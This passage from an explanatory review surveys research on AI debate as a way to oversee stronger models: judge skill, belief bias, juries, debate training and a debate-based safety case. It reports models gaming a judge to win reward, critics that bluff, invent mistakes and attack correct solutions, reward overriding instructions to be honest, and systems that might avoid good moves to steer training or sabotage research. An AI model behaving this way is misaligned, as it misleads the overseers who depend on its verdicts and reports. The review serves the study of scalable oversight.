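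Elasky and colleagues attribute the successes to two conditions. The critic must be better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. On code and logic, the successful judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 31% after debates, compared with 82% after consultancies. Its critic was also slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's objections.

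### The threshold of 2018

Irving and colleagues suggested that once a judge is skilled enough, only the debaters' abilities limit a debate. The successful pairs fit this fairly well, since each judge scored within three percentage points of its critic.

Whether a judge gains from a critic seems to depend on whether the judge can and does check an objection. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold that varies with the subject. The ability to solve the problem does not mark that threshold. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained a great deal from the critic, while the gpt-oss judge could solve 59.0% of the programming problems and gained nothing. A judge who could never have found the rule for a visual puzzle can still easily test a proposed rule on the examples given.

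In both pairs that failed on code, the critic had almost no advantage and the judge also stopped checking. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell the two conditions apart. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis.

Even in the successful experiments, a judge whose score almost equals the critic's may simply be adopting the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues found some evidence of this in June. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that fool a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect "rubber stamping".

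The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The critic in the game has no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiments show that a weak judge benefits from a stronger and honest second opinion. Debate was supposed to work without assuming either side was honest. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game is not adversarial and said they also wanted to test adversarial debates in training.

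Further argument rarely changed the verdict. On the successful code and logic pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first objection agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. With untrained debaters, then, the long chains of claim and counterclaim that give debate its power in theory have yet to show a clear benefit. Training may change this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal nearly made up for weakening the judge.

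### Judges who already believe something

A judge may also lack skill because of a mistaken belief, which was the 2018 worry about belief bias. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, Rahman's team divided human and model judges into mainstream and sceptical groups and found that debate did better than consultancy. Model judges playing a persona were more accurate than human judges and models without a persona.

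Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, on which people have weaker opinions. A participant might first say whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, then choose between two statements about the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it paid for research into them and concluded they were not viable. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second statement, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debate the statements for three rounds, and the participant chooses again.

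Carro and colleagues assigned people to five groups. Two of the groups went on to discuss the question after the debate, but first gave an individual answer, shown here:

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
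| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

These groups add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the 507 judgements in the paper's headline. Carro and colleagues adjusted the p-values with the Holm method, which makes each test stricter when many are run.

The paper's main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In that group, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. But the group had started below chance, probably through bad luck, so it had more room to improve. Two other groups did the same thing up to that point and improved less. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of ten points is a better estimate than sixteen. It is also more convincing, because 58 people switched to the right answer and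 25 to the wrong one, which would rarely happen by chance.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. A significant change in one group and no significant change in another do not prove that the groups differ. The three debate groups gained about 13 points more than the consultancy group. But only 80 people heard consultants, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in consultancy's favour to 28 in debate's.

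Consultants clearly raised average confidence, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. People who read a debate became less overconfident, and their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% sure after a debate, 74% were right.

The results on belief bias are moderately encouraging. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the right one. Neither change is significant by itself after correction, and most people who began with the wrong belief still ended up with the wrong answer.

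### What the model judges already knew

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

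Each model judged nearly 200 debates, but these covered only 100 questions, which were repeated with the order of the arguments swapped. The two judgements of a question are hardly independent, so the gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain than its p-value suggests. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancies, from 84.38% to 76.56%.

The models began with far more right answers than the people did, probably because they had read the facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge doesn't know. If so, their experiment with people is partly another test of missing information. If a person has never heard of Concorde, a debater can supply the missing fact. But the judge has to decide whom to believe, because nobody checks the debaters' facts, whereas a program checked quotations in the QuALITY debates.

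To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told the judge models to hold a particular view of each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Other models partly corrected their errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The judges were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the differences between models may reflect how each handles conflicting instructions rather than how it revises its beliefs.

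### Systematic errors and juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) formulates the worry about judges theoretically. A debater hacks the judge by winning approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and it proposes juries as a possible remedy.

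Systematic errors are worse than random ones because debaters influence where a debate ends. Suppose a judge misjudges one claim in a hundred. If the debate ended on a random claim, a liar would benefit about once in a hundred debates. But if the judge always misjudges claims of a recognisable kind, such as those about small probabilities, the liar can build a case that leads to one every time. The judge's average error rate is then a poor measure of safety, which depends on the claim the judge is most likely to misjudge among those the liar can reach.

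A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If each juror is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three jurors is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of seven is wrong 3.3% of the time. If the jurors all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many jurors there are.

Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. Most of this gain came from the debate itself. Individuals in the three debate groups were right 58.6% of the time afterwards, so voting added about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the juries' accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two juries out of 72.

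Carro and colleagues built panels of model judges, some told to hold the true view and some the false one. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, larger panels were no more accurate than small ones. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave in to the majority. In three-judge panels without a forced consensus, 25.8% of the minority judges who were right gave up their answer, while only 17.7% of those who were wrong adopted the right one.

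Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, each judge with its own persona, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Different models may also make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that check whether answers are correct, the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

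These results agree with the prediction that voting cannot correct an error the jurors share, though this already follows from simple arithmetic. It is harder to know whether a jury can withstand debaters who search for its weaknesses. Carro's debaters could not search for them because they had to argue for fixed statements.

### Letting the debaters agree

Weak judges may struggle to choose between two clever arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow an idea from human mediation and have the arguers try to settle the matter themselves. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, which may be a premise or a step of reasoning. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or run out of turns, and the judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

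Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement resolution with debates in which neither model may change its answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. They kept only questions where the two answers differed and at least one was right, so the judge did no better with debate than by tossing a coin between the answers, which would have scored about 50%.

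They also prove that disagreement resolution does better when the judge is weak enough and the models have a realistic sense of how likely they are to be right. The idea is easy to see with a judge who accepts whatever the models agree on and otherwise tosses a coin:

chance of a right verdict = ½ + ½ × (chance of agreeing on the truth − chance of agreeing on a falsehood)

If the models agree on the truth in 50% of cases and on a falsehood in 25%, a judge with no skill, who guesses when they disagree, is right 62.5% of the time. In a debate the models never agree, so the same judge is right only 50% of the time. But the proof assumes that a judge with no skill learns nothing from a debate, whereas the 2018 proposal left experiments to test whether debate can help a judge who could not otherwise find the answer.

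Disagreement resolution, the rival protocol, also depends on models that follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues assume this and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but theirs seems more vulnerable. Two copies of a dishonest model could immediately agree on a falsehood, and a judge who trusts agreement would accept it. Debate at least rewards one of them for objecting. Disagreement resolution is probably better for getting answers from models that are already trying to be right, but debate was designed to solve a different problem.

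### A prediction or a boundary?

The theory *predicted* Kenton's finding that debate beats consultancy, but as with the hidden-text debates, common opinion would have predicted it too. Irving and colleagues had *left open* whether debate helps a judge more than thinking alone does. With untrained debaters, it sometimes does, but most of the conditions for this were proposed only after the results were known.

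One example is the idea that debate helps only when the gap in ability between judge and debater falls in a middle range. Kenton and colleagues attributed their failures to one judge being too weak and another too similar to the debaters. Carro and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own judges, but only tentatively, because they did not vary the gap directly. Like the 2018 threshold, such a range can excuse almost any failure unless its limits are specified. It also fits some of the data badly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with almost the same accuracy on Carro's questions, but debate raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other. Human judges, who were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability, improved when the weakest models did not.

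Irving and colleagues deserve some credit for proposing a threshold of judge skill before anyone had run these experiments. But they gave no way to measure it, and Elasky and colleagues identified the relevant skill only by comparing pairs that had already succeeded or failed. The label *accommodated* therefore applies to their two conditions.

Elasky's conditions are still an improvement on a vague middle range, because a developer can check them beforehand by testing the critic and the judge separately. In a first test on mathematics, the larger Qwen pair succeeded again and the smaller one failed again, while the gpt-oss pair's result depended on which comparison was used. The test was imperfect because Elasky and colleagues had already run pilot debates in mathematics when they published the conditions. Also, if judges mostly copy their critics, a better critic will improve their verdicts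 almost by definition. A more demanding test would be to predict a pair in which the judge ends up more accurate than the critic because it has caught the critic's mistakes.

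## Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work with systems that had played many debates and learned from the verdicts. Most later experiments used people, or language models not trained to debate. Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a model to be persuasive than best-of-16 sampling does, and it can teach the model tricks it would almost never have tried before training. NYU's Alignment Research Group called training an important next step because it would test whether debate "can withstand optimization pressure".

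Researchers can measure success by how often the judge picks the right side or by how often the trained model's own answers are right. The second measure matters more, because users of a trained model would see only its opening answer. But it makes sense only if the model chooses its answers, and researchers assigned them in the first training experiments.

### Claude 2 makes an opening statement

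Radhakrishnan (2023), in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes debates between copies of Claude 2 about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. A debater's reward was larger the more strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other one. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, trained at the same time and learned from the right answers to about 1,600 questions. On 500 other questions, judges scored as follows:

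| Training steps | Judge who read the debate | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The gain of 4.6 percentage points comes from training the judge, because each figure in the middle column is an average over weak and strong debaters. Radhakrishnan had also hoped that stronger debaters would make the judge more accurate, but saw no strong effect. He thought the models of the time were probably not capable enough. Later experiments could test this explanation, since it implied that the trend should appear in them.

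The work was part of a joint plan by Anthropic and NYU that departed from the 2018 design. In the plan, the judge considers the whole transcript instead of one disputed point, and a debate may end undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Allowing undecided debates is meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, but some questions might then never be answered.

### Nearly twice as many quotations

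The trend appeared a year later, with smaller debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the same kind of hidden-story debate. Before training, their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. They first fine-tuned the judge on the verdicts of the human judges in Michael's and Khan's studies, which made it more accurate and less overconfident.

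The debaters first learned to imitate existing transcripts. They then practised against themselves, writing two versions of each speech, and learned to prefer the version that did better with the judge. The usual form of this method, direct preference optimisation, takes into account only which version is better. Arnesen's version also uses the size of the difference:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (judge's confidence after speech 1 − judge's confidence after speech 2)))

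If speech 1 leaves the judge 80% confident in the debater's answer and speech 2 leaves it 60% confident, the debater is trained to prefer speech 1 about 80% of the time. If the figures are 61% and 60%, the target is only 52%, so the debater learns little from a difference that may be noise. The debaters' rewards did not depend on which answer was right.

Before debate training, the debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and afterwards it won 67%. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but judges became no more accurate with them. After training, the debaters' speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, which had not been a judge in training, but the consultants' skills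 carried over less well, so having an opponent seems to discourage tricks that work on only one judge.

Arnesen and his co-authors also separated the benefits of debate with two new versions of consultancy:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two opposed consultants, in separate transcripts | 72% |
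| Double consultancy | The same two consultants, in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows require no reply to an opponent. The other two may come from differences in the debaters' training, since judges did equally well with single-turn debates. The result supports Khan's finding that more skilled debaters help the judge, and shows that it still holds after some training. But these debaters, like Khan's, seem to succeed more by finding evidence than by refuting lies.

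### Fifty solutions and 2,500 critiques

In the training experiments of 2026, the model chooses its answer. The experiments use a proposer and a critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, but here the critic wins if the judge rejects the solution. Full training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a debate research group, used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026).

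For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave each exchange a score, which was its probability of accepting the solution. Gould and colleagues could then calculate how a proposer would do if it drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution comes r-th in a ranking of all N solutions from worst to best, the chance of keeping it is

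(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

When n = 1, each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being chosen, and raising n to 10 gives the judge's favourite an 18% chance. A separate setting for the critic favours critiques that lower the score. Gould and colleagues could therefore optimise one player harder without changing the other, which is difficult when a single model is learning both roles.

When the proposer was made to try harder on programming problems without a critic, the judge accepted more solutions but fewer of them were right, which is the pattern judge hacking would produce. Adding a critic generally raised the proposer's accuracy, but making the critic try harder as well made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where extra thinking by the proposer was more useful than debate.

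On some programming problems, a more determined critic did seem to help, because it found an input on which the program failed. One published example is less reassuring, because the strong critique's calculation was also wrong. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. The simplest test is a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row, which takes 5 steps on average. A weak critique calculated 6, which matches the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique calculated 4, and that chance fell to zero.

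Gould and colleagues count the strong critique as a success, but the arithmetic it used to persuade the judge to reject the formula is wrong, as is the formula itself. The correct average is 5 steps. The first step always reaches one end. From there, every two steps have an even chance of reaching the other end, so the rest of the walk takes 4 steps on average.

If a fixed critic does as well as one that keeps improving, debate loses part of its original rationale, which was to have two equally skilled opponents improve together. Gould and colleagues do not consider the question settled. Their main experiments used only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as the critic generated more critiques. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over them made the judge's score more reliable, while picking the most damaging one added little in most cases. Sampling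 also treats each problem separately, so it cannot show a model learning a trick that works on thousands of problems, which can happen in training.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) did train both players, in a study that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses alongside its own results. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were competition questions with known answers from the MATH dataset. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the true answers. They expected debate to do better than the first and worse than the second.

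That happened with the Llama judge. The proposer's solutions improved under every method, and debate came between the other two. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, because this judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start. The curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different. Wells and colleagues also admit they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

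Meanwhile, in the longer form of the debate, in which the critic speaks twice, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in strong language. Sometimes it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

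The solutions kept improving under such a judge, which is possible if the judge is more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge gives the right verdict only 35% of the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as an incorrect one. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the proposer can learn from that difference even if it usually loses.

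Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. They suggest punishing the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides submit final statements at the same time, a remedy Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Wells and colleagues do not know whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or leave researchers "playing 'whack-a-mole'" with subtler failures.

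### A critic with a word limit

The most encouraging results so far come from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts determine another's rewards. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them alone. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

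The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one run that shows what training could achieve with an answer key:

| What the proposer's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
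| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and the critic's effect after the peak matters more. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without one it fell while the proposer's reward kept rising. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when accuracy had peaked.

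To measure the judge's quality, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and rejects 21 of the 30 incorrect ones scores 0.61. A more gullible judge that accepts 69 of the correct ones but rejects only 6 of the incorrect ones scores 0.33, even though 75% of its verdicts are right.

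Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily. The proposer learned to sound authoritative and rely on shortcuts it had not justified, and the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the score held up for much longer.

The comparison rests on four runs with debate, three without and only one with true answers, so the 45% figure is rough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because several attempts at one problem are not independent evidence. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the game stable. Slower learning alone might delay judge hacking, so a baseline trained at the same rate would help. Their experiments with a weaker judge partly address this concern, because the length of the debate also made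 a difference in those experiments.

### Weaker judges and bad instructions

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expected a judge that could not solve the problems alone to gain more from a longer debate. To test this, they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. This weakened judge performed worst with no critic, better with one critique and best when the proposer could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the proposer trained with the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge had gained nothing from the extra reply in preliminary tests.

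This is the clearest successful prediction in the training experiments, and it was fairly risky, because studies of untrained debaters, including that of Elasky and colleagues, had found that further rounds helped little. In the transcripts, however, critics facing the weakened judge often bluffed and made false claims about what the proposer had written, and proposers answered with emphatic accusations of their own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read both the criticism and the reply. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a reply helps the judge than that debaters will reply honestly.

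In another test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. In one version with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The proposer still became about as accurate as usual, but the judge's verdicts were worse and the critic never stopped inventing mistakes.

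The proposer also recovered without a critic, so debate explains only part of the recovery. It was probably easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model that had acquired a dishonest goal through training might not give it up as easily as it would an instruction in its prompt.

### What the word limit buys and what it costs

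All these results depend on limiting the length of critiques. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for longer critiques, though the critic could reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. In a post about the paper, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default.

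The designers added the word limit as an accommodation after seeing the critic take over, though the 2018 game also used short statements. The limit is not finely tuned, since training went much the same way at all three lengths. But at 150 words the critic was already becoming more aggressive and sometimes dominated, so the limit may not be able to go much higher. A more capable critic might need fewer words to mislead the same judge.

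A word limit can also keep out good arguments. Some mistakes in a proof take more than 150 words to explain to someone who could not have found them, so a critic who has to be brief may skip them and attack something more obvious. A weak judge most needs help with these subtle mistakes.

The researchers could use an answer key to check whether the game was balanced. A developer without one could still notice if the critic won almost every debate, but it would be harder to notice if the critic won slightly too often, or if the limit was so tight that serious mistakes went unmentioned.

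### Why the two studies disagree

One study reports that debate training leads to judge hacking, and the other that it reduces judge hacking. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wells | Kenton and Janzer |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Competition maths that the debaters could mostly solve | Harder competition maths |
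| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or the proposer in the longer version |

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. They think Qwen3-30B had little left to learn from MATH as a proposer or critic, which is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. A critic that cannot improve by finding more mistakes can still improve by becoming more persuasive. This explanation is plausible for the Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect at the start. It explains less about the Llama judge, which had plenty to learn from good critiques and was easier to hack.

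The length of the critiques is probably a better explanation. Critics in Wells's study could write several hundred words, and DeepMind's critics dominated the game when their length wasn't limited, so both teams saw much the same failure without a limit. The strength of the judge matters too, since DeepMind's critics also relied on bluffing when the judge was weaker. A direct test of whether length explains the failure would be to limit Wells's critics to 100 words and change nothing else.

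The two teams also mean slightly different things by judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues were mainly concerned with a proposer persuading the judge to accept wrong solutions, which a critic helps to prevent. Wells and colleagues found a critic persuading the judge to reject correct ones. Debate can reduce the first kind of error while increasing the second. Either kind lowers the Matthews coefficient, so the steady scores at DeepMind suggest that its critics did not simply replace one kind of error with the other.

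### Honest equilibrium, stable self-play and no lost capability

Irving and colleagues hoped that, in equilibrium, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The proposers in these experiments moved in that direction, at least in their final answers, but the critics did not. DeepMind's researchers told one group of critics to confirm correct solutions and mention only serious mistakes, and told another to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups behaved the same way, attacking almost everything and often quibbling over the wording of the problem. The reward had overridden the instruction to be honest, just as it overrode the instruction to give wrong answers.

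For the critic, this result is consistent with the rules of the game but goes against the hope of 2018, so it is labeled *contradicted*. A defender could reply that the hope applies only in equilibrium and only with a sufficiently skilled judge. But DeepMind's debaters had largely stopped improving by the end of training, so if they were close to an equilibrium, the critic was not honest in it.

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team now require only the proposer's first answer to be honest, because developers discard everything else after training. In their post, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and say that a critic may lie without the protocol having failed. This allows for the critics' behaviour and is consistent with the 2018 plan to use only the opening answer. However, the same model learns both roles, so half of its training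 rewards it for discrediting solutions, including correct ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

Another experiment bears on the central claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the true answers. The critic learned fairly well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Either way, a critic that can recognise a false solution may still have trouble convincing this judge that it is false.

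The experiments gave more support to the hope that self-play would be stable. Irving and colleagues feared that training would cycle, with debaters forgetting how to expose lies. To check for this, DeepMind's researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of one training run. Later versions beat earlier ones at first, and this progress levelled off about 40% of the way through the run without clear signs of cycling. However, the researchers compared only neighbouring stages. Testing whether a late critic had forgotten how to catch an early proposer's mistakes would require matching players from opposite ends of the run.

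The stability required the lower learning rate and the word limit. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This conflicts with Gould's finding that a fixed critic is enough, perhaps because a proposer in training has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Guan and Hou's small models never reached useful play under the prover-estimator rules.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a reason to treat stability as a separate problem. If both debaters already know how the judge decides, a proposer playing to win will always give the true answer with an argument that nobody can refute. Real debaters have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts, and they may discover its errors as they do. In DeepMind's experiments, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suspect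 this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

Whether debate preserves a model's capability depends on what a developer would do instead. Where true answers are available, training on them gave 77.3%, which was 2.6 points higher than debate, and debate also required longer training and more complicated software. Where true answers are not available, the obvious alternative is to train on the judge's verdicts alone, and debate did better than that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions and having the proposer write in short numbered steps, but both did worse than the plain baseline.

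So far, this advantage has appeared only in mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong. The researchers expect a model judge to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions of value or taste. Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help weaker model judges with factual claims, and they doubt that such judges can be trusted with fully automated training.

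## The safety case for debate and the assumptions it adds

Debate training has so far brought modest gains in mathematics, under a word limit. A developer who wanted to rely on a system trained this way would need what engineers in safety-critical industries call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for debate. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and one of them, Irving, was the lead author of the 2018 proposal.

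The safety case is a sketch because the details are hypothetical and much of the evidence does not exist yet. It covers an AI system that is slightly better than people at AI research and works for an AI company, inside a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send the system a question, and about 12 hours later it returns something like a research paper on work that would take a person one or two weeks. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with invented results.

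Buhl and colleagues argue for four claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well, a system that plays well is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm. "Honest" here means that the system's answers are correct.

### Has training found the best play?

The first claim requires a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play well, and evidence that training has produced such debaters. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns as a sign that training has settled. But training can settle without producing debaters that play well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

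Buhl and colleagues argue that training would settle near the best possible play. They cite a result that computers can quickly solve leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game.

Training also reinforces only the moves a system tries, and a system might deliberately avoid some good moves to keep training from reinforcing them. The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters have not passed up strategies that would have scored much higher. One test would be to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her score barely falls, her play was probably already close to the best, although this depends on Bob exploring well. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. They also say that their reason for treating exploration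 as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for its evidence blank.

### From good play to correct answers

Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the second claim compares them with the output of an imaginary procedure called M. M lists every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge evaluate every path through them, which would take far too much computation to run. The sketch works only if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true.

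The main threat to the match between debate and M is obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues were counting on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to deal with them. Because the match is only approximate, the sketch also relies on the stability condition, and it leaves the space for evidence of that condition blank too.

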